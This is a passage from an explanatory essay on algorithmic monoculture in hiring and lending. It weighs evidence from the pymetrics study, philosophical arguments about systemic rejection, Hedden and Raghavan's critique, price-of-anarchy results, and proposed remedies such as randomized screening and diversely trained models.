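The study can't rule out that some applicants were weaker than others, because it measured neither their quality nor how well the models predicted performance at work. For example, one applicant was recommended by 52 of the 495 models. Ten models picked at random would all reject that person about 33% of the time, even if each model decided independently at those odds. A few such applicants are enough to raise the overall rate far above the baseline. They might do badly in most jobs, or the games might measure them badly, and the data would look the same in either case.

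The Pymetrics games are a plausible example of a harmful shared component. Pymetrics stored each applicant's results and reused them for 330 days, so the low scores of someone who played while ill or distracted would count in every application that used the games during that period. Separate tests would give that person a new chance with each application. Someone who sends the same badly written résumé to several companies has a similar problem, but can rewrite it after a few rejections.

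The main argument that the vendor made a difference is a comparison with the invented applicants of Kline, Rose and Walters, whose rejections fitted the independence baseline. Those résumés were meant to be about equally appealing, so the study's design favours independence. Kline and his colleagues also did not generally send one résumé to several employers, so Bommasani and colleagues had to count résumés as one applicant if they matched on name, race, gender and a few other traits.

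The two datasets also differ in their applicants and outcomes. The pymetrics applicants were spread around the world and sought jobs up to director level, while the invented applicants sought entry-level work near their supposed homes. The outcome for pymetrics applications was whether they received a recommendation, and more than half did. For the invented applications, it was whether the employer called back, which happened about a quarter of the time.

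Of the invented applicants with ten applications, 3.2% heard back from nobody, close to the 4% at pymetrics. With four applications, 29% heard back from nobody, almost three times the corresponding pymetrics rate. Callbacks are harder to get than recommendations, so these rates are not a fair comparison of the two ways of hiring. The study is evidence that rejections overlap, but it gives no reason to think one vendor shuts out more people in total than 108 separate employers would.

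A convincing test would put the same real applicants through several unrelated vendors' systems and compare the overlap in who is rejected between vendors with the overlap within one vendor. The researchers had data from only one vendor and knew of no workable way to get data from others.

The employers shared a set of games and a way of training models on them, but no foundation model. The study supports the component-sharing hypothesis in its broad form, but it doesn't show how much employers' rejections would overlap if they all screened résumés with adaptations of one language model. The simulations by Kim and colleagues and by Bone and colleagues are closer to that case, but they include no real applicants or employers.

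## When rejection by every decision-maker is a wrong

The hiring data show rejections overlapping more than chance predicts, but an overlap is not yet an injustice. Anyone who thinks that monoculture wrongs the people it excludes needs three premises:

1. Monoculture shuts some people out of every opportunity of a certain kind, such as every job or every loan.
2. Losing all of these opportunities is worse in kind than suffering separate refusals.
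3. A feasible alternative would prevent some of this exclusion, and would not just move it to other people.

In an unpublished manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan describe, Creel draws on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, in which an arrangement is wrong if the people who bear its burdens could reasonably reject it. She thinks people excluded by a monoculture could reasonably reject it if some easily adopted alternative would reduce exclusion.

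### Why losing every option might be different

In 2022 Bommasani and colleagues based their case on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's view that people in a just society relate to one another as equals. On this view, companies may rank candidates, and those in the same industry will often agree, but one ranking should not govern a whole industry or region so thoroughly that some people can't work at all. People who can't get any job have no real choice of occupation, and people rejected by every college will struggle to develop their talents. Others may come to look down on them, which makes it harder for them to take part as equal citizens.

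The paper also draws on Joseph Raz's view that autonomy means having enough options of sufficiently different kinds. A person rejected for one job still has such options, but loses them if rejected for every job. The harm therefore has a threshold, which is why Bommasani and colleagues counted only the people whom every system fails.

That threshold is hard to apply to a large labour market. In the pymetrics simulation, every applicant got a recommendation from some model, so nobody was completely shut out. Bommasani and colleagues allowed that losing a large share of opportunities may be enough in some contexts. Anderson's argument doesn't seem to require rejection by every decision-maker either, since a person who applies for two years before a recruiter reads the application is hardly an equal participant. If so, the harm comes in degrees, and someone has to decide how much exclusion is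 too much.

Creel and Deborah Hellman first asked whether a single arbitrary decision wrongs anyone. Suppose a manager interviews only people with purple shoelaces. Creel and Hellman argued that a rejected applicant has no complaint unless the employer acts on a reason such as race or has made some promise. They thought her most plausible complaint was that the rule doesn't serve the manager's own aims, but it would be odd to insist that an employer owes her a duty to pursue its own interests efficiently.

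This changes when one system, which Creel and Hellman called an "algorithmic leviathan", applies the same rule across an industry. Exclusion on that scale is harmful enough to need a justification. Employers' interests count in favour of an accurate rule, but nothing counts in favour of an arbitrary one. This holds even if the algorithm passes the usual fairness tests. Creel and Hellman therefore cared more about making decisions vary across the industry than about making each one less arbitrary.

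Systemic rejection is not always a wrong. Some people deserve to be rejected everywhere, and Bommasani and colleagues conceded that when applicants outnumber jobs, some must go without one. They said the severity of the harm depends on the context.

### What a fixed number of jobs implies

Hedden and Raghavan dispute the premise that monoculture shuts more people out. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will not get one, whether or not the employers share an algorithm. A rejection from one firm doesn't imply a rejection from the next, because the first firm's runner-up may be the best candidate still available. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023), Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg make the same point about large markets in which firms or colleges have limited places.

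Hedden and Raghavan think the contrary intuition comes from imagining firms that hire everyone above a fixed score. Polyculture does get more people hired in that case, but only because there are more jobs.

Their smallest example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that each hire one person. Firm 1 chooses first, and every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share an algorithm, there are six possible rankings, and C gets no job in the two that rank C last. If they use separate algorithms, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of rankings. C gets no job when Firm 1 ranks A or B first (four of its six rankings) and Firm 2 ranks the other one above C (three of its six). This happens in 4 × 3 = 12 of the 36 pairs, so C's chance of getting no job is one third in both cases.

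The same reasoning applies to groups. If nobody knows anything about the algorithms, every set of ten people is equally likely to go without under either system, so polyculture gives a minority no extra protection. The 90 algorithms are unlikely to all rank its members in the bottom ten, but people can miss out without being ranked that low. Someone whom all 90 algorithms rank second gets nothing if each ranks a different person first.

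Knowing more about the available algorithms can favor either monoculture or polyculture. If every algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, monoculture is certain to exclude a whole group, while polyculture might not. If no algorithm does this, monoculture won't exclude a whole group, but polyculture still might by accident. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and fix when one ranking determines all the outcomes.

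A critic could object to people's chances instead of their outcomes, since a shared algorithm gives each person a chance of either 0 or 1 while polyculture gives most people something in between. The philosopher John Broome holds that people with equal claims to an indivisible good should get equal chances of it, and that people with unequal claims should get proportional chances. Hedden and Raghavan doubt the part about unequal claims, since perhaps the best-qualified candidate should get the job. They also show that Broome's view needn't favour polyculture. If two candidates deserve chances of 0.9 and 0.1, a system that gives them 1 and 0 is closer to what they deserve than one that gives them 0.5 each. A single algorithm can also include some randomness, so it needn't give everyone a chance of 0 or 1.

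These arguments refute the simple claim that sharing an algorithm leaves more people without jobs. Hedden and Raghavan mention one small exception. If firms all pursue the same candidates, some vacancies may go unfilled.

Creel doesn't appear to have answered the critique in print. In the abstract of her earlier talk for MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025), she asks whether such exclusion is unfair only if it correlates with bias. According to Hedden and Raghavan, she argues in her manuscript that the harm can't be reduced to discrimination, so their points about groups leave much of her case unrefuted.

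### Where no quota binds

Hedden and Raghavan extend their argument to college places and credit. Colleges have a limited number of places, but it is less clear that lenders have a limited number of loans. In the earlier example of two lenders and 1,000 applicants who would all repay, 800 people can borrow if the lenders share a model and 960 can if the lenders' mistakes are independent. By Hedden and Raghavan's reasoning, this comparison assumes that the lenders have money for 160 more loans. If they can fund only 800, 200 people go without a loan either way.

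That is correct, but the 160 extra borrowers would all repay, so a lender that can raise more money has a reason to lend to them. A bank's funds may be fixed this month but grow over several years. If they do grow, a shared mistake can reduce the total number of people who get credit.

Medical diagnosis is a clearer case. If a program overlooks one patient's skin cancer, no other patient gets a correct diagnosis in exchange. A second program that makes different mistakes could help that patient without taking anything from other patients, whereas a copy of the first would miss the same cancer. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. They accept that a shared ranking would probably exclude more people from film awards, because every jury can choose the same actor. However, they expect juries to differ on purpose to keep their audiences.

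Job screening falls somewhere between these cases. The number of jobs may be fixed, but the number of applications that a human reads is not. Pymetrics used a fixed cutoff score, so its models could have given more people at least one recommendation without any new jobs. Creel is concerned with exclusion at the screening stage, and counts an applicant as having a chance only if the algorithm's score guarantees "human consideration".

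Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the title when the season began. They grant that an interview gives a candidate practice and some confidence, but they think consideration is usually worth little unless it changes who gets the job. That seems right about an applicant who never learns that a recruiter read her file. But one purpose of human review is to change who gets the job, by catching people whom the algorithm has misjudged. Their model leaves this out because it assumes that algorithms do all the hiring. They defend this as the extreme case, and say that if it is fairly harmless then milder cases probably are too. That doesn't follow if the harm to excluded applicants is the loss of the human check.

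### Who goes without, and for how long

Where the number of jobs is fixed, the dispute turns to which people miss out, for how long, and for what reason.

When three equally good candidates compete each year for two one-year jobs, one is always left unemployed. If the firms share a ranking that never changes, the same person is out of work every year for five years. If they draw fresh rankings every year, the chance that the same person misses out all five times is 1 in 81. A yearly count of the unemployed is the same in both cases, but five years out of work for one person is probably worse than the same five years spread across several people. In the 2026 hiring study, Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that long unemployment itself makes interviews less likely.

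The change in rankings is what matters in this example, and a single algorithm's rankings can change too. Hedden and Raghavan expect any decent algorithm to respond to new qualifications and recent work. They also show that under polyculture, the same candidate can keep missing out even when the rankings change. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. A and C get the jobs. If both firms completely reverse their rankings the next year, A and C get the jobs again, and B misses out twice. If the firms had shared a ranking, reversing it would have changed who missed out.

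So whether monoculture prolongs unemployment is an open empirical question. If it does, the most likely reason is a failure to learn. A platform that has wrongly rated someone as a poor candidate may never show that person to a recruiter, and so never get the evidence that would correct its mistake. Hedden and Raghavan regard this as perhaps the best objection to monoculture. They proved that, when everyone picks whatever looks best so far, the better of two options is identified more often in the long run with separate pools of information than with one shared pool. The problem is smaller in hiring, because firms can't all have the top candidate and some must try others. Even so, in their simulation of 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring, polyculture produced more learning than an ordinary monoculture.

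The reason for an exclusion also matters. Peng and Garg found that, other things being equal, firms select worse applicants under monoculture. When many firms evaluate independently, an applicant needs only one score above the cutoff, so their highest score decides whether they get a job. As the number of firms grows, the chance that only the best applicants get jobs approaches 1, provided that large errors are rare enough. (If large errors are common, hiring approaches a lottery.) Under these assumptions, monoculture leaves the same number of people without work, but more of them deserved a job on merit. Those people have a complaint even if no extra jobs exist.

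### What the firms lose

Employers also lose when a shared algorithm picks worse candidates, but this harm is separate from the wrong to rejected applicants. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in 2021 that firms can each do best by adopting a shared algorithm and still hire worse candidates overall. They didn't establish how large the loss could be.

In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that the price of anarchy is at most 2 for any number of firms. (The 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg.) The price of anarchy is the best total value the firms could achieve with the sources of advice they have, divided by the total value they get in the worst equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no firm gains by switching source alone.

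The proof compares the people firms hire in the best arrangement with those they hire in equilibrium. If, in equilibrium, firms earlier in the order have already taken candidates worth at least half of the best total, then the equilibrium hires are worth at least half too. Otherwise, more than half of the value was still available when each firm's turn came. A firm could have switched to the source it uses in the best arrangement and, on average, hired someone at least as good. Since no firm wants to switch, the firms must already be getting at least that much.

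Losing half the value would still be a lot, and nearly that much can be lost when only two candidates in a huge pool are any good and they are almost equally good. One source might always rank the better of the two first but rank everyone else at random, while another puts both near the top. Every firm may prefer the first source, because it guarantees the best candidate to whichever firm chooses first. If they all use it, the firms together hire one good person when they could have hired two.

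The bound also holds only if, for any two candidates, a ranking is at least as likely to put them in the right order as in the wrong one, wherever the other candidates are ranked. Systematic bias can violate this condition, so the result is least reassuring about biased systems, which are the ones critics worry about most. If the right order may be only half as likely as the wrong one, the bound rises from 2 to 5. With no condition at all, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

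It also gives no information about which applicants suffer. In Peng and Garg's model, as in the simulation by Kim and colleagues, monoculture benefits the applicants who succeed and makes extra applications less useful. This reduces an advantage wealthier applicants tend to have.

### Whether an alternative would help

As an alternative, Creel would prefer that each firm add some randomness to its screening. She proposed something similar in a 2024 talk at Rutgers. Hedden and Raghavan also cite a 2024 paper by Shomik Jain, Creel and Ashia Wilson, who used Broome's theory to argue that there should be some randomization when machine learning is used to allocate scarce resources.

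A small amount of randomness can make it much less likely that every firm rejects the same applicant. Suppose ten firms share an algorithm that rejects a certain applicant, but each firm passes a randomly chosen 10% of rejected applicants to a recruiter. The chance that all ten still reject her at this stage falls from 100% to about 35%. At the average pymetrics position, this would mean reading about 100 more applications, on top of the roughly 1,400 that the models already recommended. Each firm must make its own random selection, because if the vendor selects once for each applicant and reuses the result, the applicants who aren't selected are again rejected by every firm.

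This makes the third premise fairly plausible for human consideration, which firms can extend at modest cost. The premise is weaker for jobs, because a randomly chosen applicant who gets a job takes it from somebody else, so the case for randomness has to be that it spreads the burden more fairly. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2024) prioritizes relieving severe bottlenecks and giving many different people a range of opportunities. That aim fits screening better than it fits the final choice between two candidates for one post.

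Hedden and Raghavan prefer an ensemble, which combines many algorithms into one. They simulated 1,000 candidates whom firms could assess only imperfectly. Firms hired the best people when they all used the average of their separate assessments. Separate assessments did almost as well, and a single assessment of ordinary quality did worse. But a real ensemble would need the information that each firm now collects for itself, such as one firm's personality test and another's search of social media, and Hedden and Raghavan admit that this may not be practical. An ensemble also gives every firm the same ranking, so although it should misjudge fewer people, those people still can't apply to a firm that would assess them differently.

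A third approach is to train different models for different firms. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, asked whether one dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. The answer depends on the source of the mistake, because training usually involves random choices, and if those explain a person's rejection, retraining on the same data may produce a model that accepts her. Their guarantee requires a stable training method, one that nearly always gives her the same answer on different datasets when the random choices are the same. Suppose such a method gets her wrong 10% of the time and gives matching answers 99% of the time. Then for at least 90% of datasets, the chance that three retrained models all get her wrong is at most 2.7%.

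Retraining can't supply missing information. Suppose a group of good borrowers makes up 1% of the population, and a model rejects all of them unless its training data includes at least one. If three lenders train on the same 300 records, there is about a 5% chance that no record comes from this group and all three lenders reject its members. If the lenders instead split the data and train on 100 records each, the chance that all three reject the group is still 5%, because that happens only when none of the 300 records comes from it. But each lender now has a 37% chance of rejecting the group, so the chance that at least one does rises to 75%. Cohen and colleagues proved that in cases like this only more data can solve the problem.

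Splitting the data does help in some other settings. When some rule in the set under consideration fits the data perfectly, two models trained on separate halves have a better guarantee on average joint failure than the standard guarantee for one model trained on all the data. But each of the two models may be less accurate, which matters to the firms that use them. The 2022 experiments in which separate samples reduced homogenization avoided this loss of accuracy only by using two or three times as much data in total. Cohen and colleagues leave systems that share a pretrained model to future work, so their results don't yet show how to fix a flaw that comes from a foundation model.

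### Why no single firm can fix it

An employer can't see other firms' decisions, so it can't tell which of the applicants it rejects have also been rejected by all the others. Even if it could, it would have only a few jobs to offer them. In 2022 Bommasani and colleagues noted that homogenization isn't attributable to any one organization, and that firms may have little incentive to reduce it. A firm benefits immediately from a more accurate model, while the harm to excluded people builds up slowly and the firm doesn't bear it. They thought regulation might be necessary.

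Hedden and Raghavan put more trust in competition, since a firm that looks for information its rivals lack can hire good people they overlook. Competition should help when the overlooked people are numerous and easy to identify. It helps less when the shared model misjudges someone for an obscure reason, because finding that person may cost a firm more than it gains.

In the 2026 hiring study Bommasani and colleagues made four recommendations:

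- Regulators and auditors should check for racial disparities in each position separately.
- Agencies should watch for systemic rejection, for example by tracking how long people search for work or by using their investigative powers to get vendors' data.
- Agencies should find out how common monoculture is in hiring.
- Legislators should consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the European Union's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms.

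All four are ways to find out what is happening without requiring a vendor or employer to change a decision. Creel and Hellman had gone further, suggesting that it be illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending. But models from different companies can also reject the same people, so a limit on market share could break up a vendor and still leave the same applicants with no interviews.
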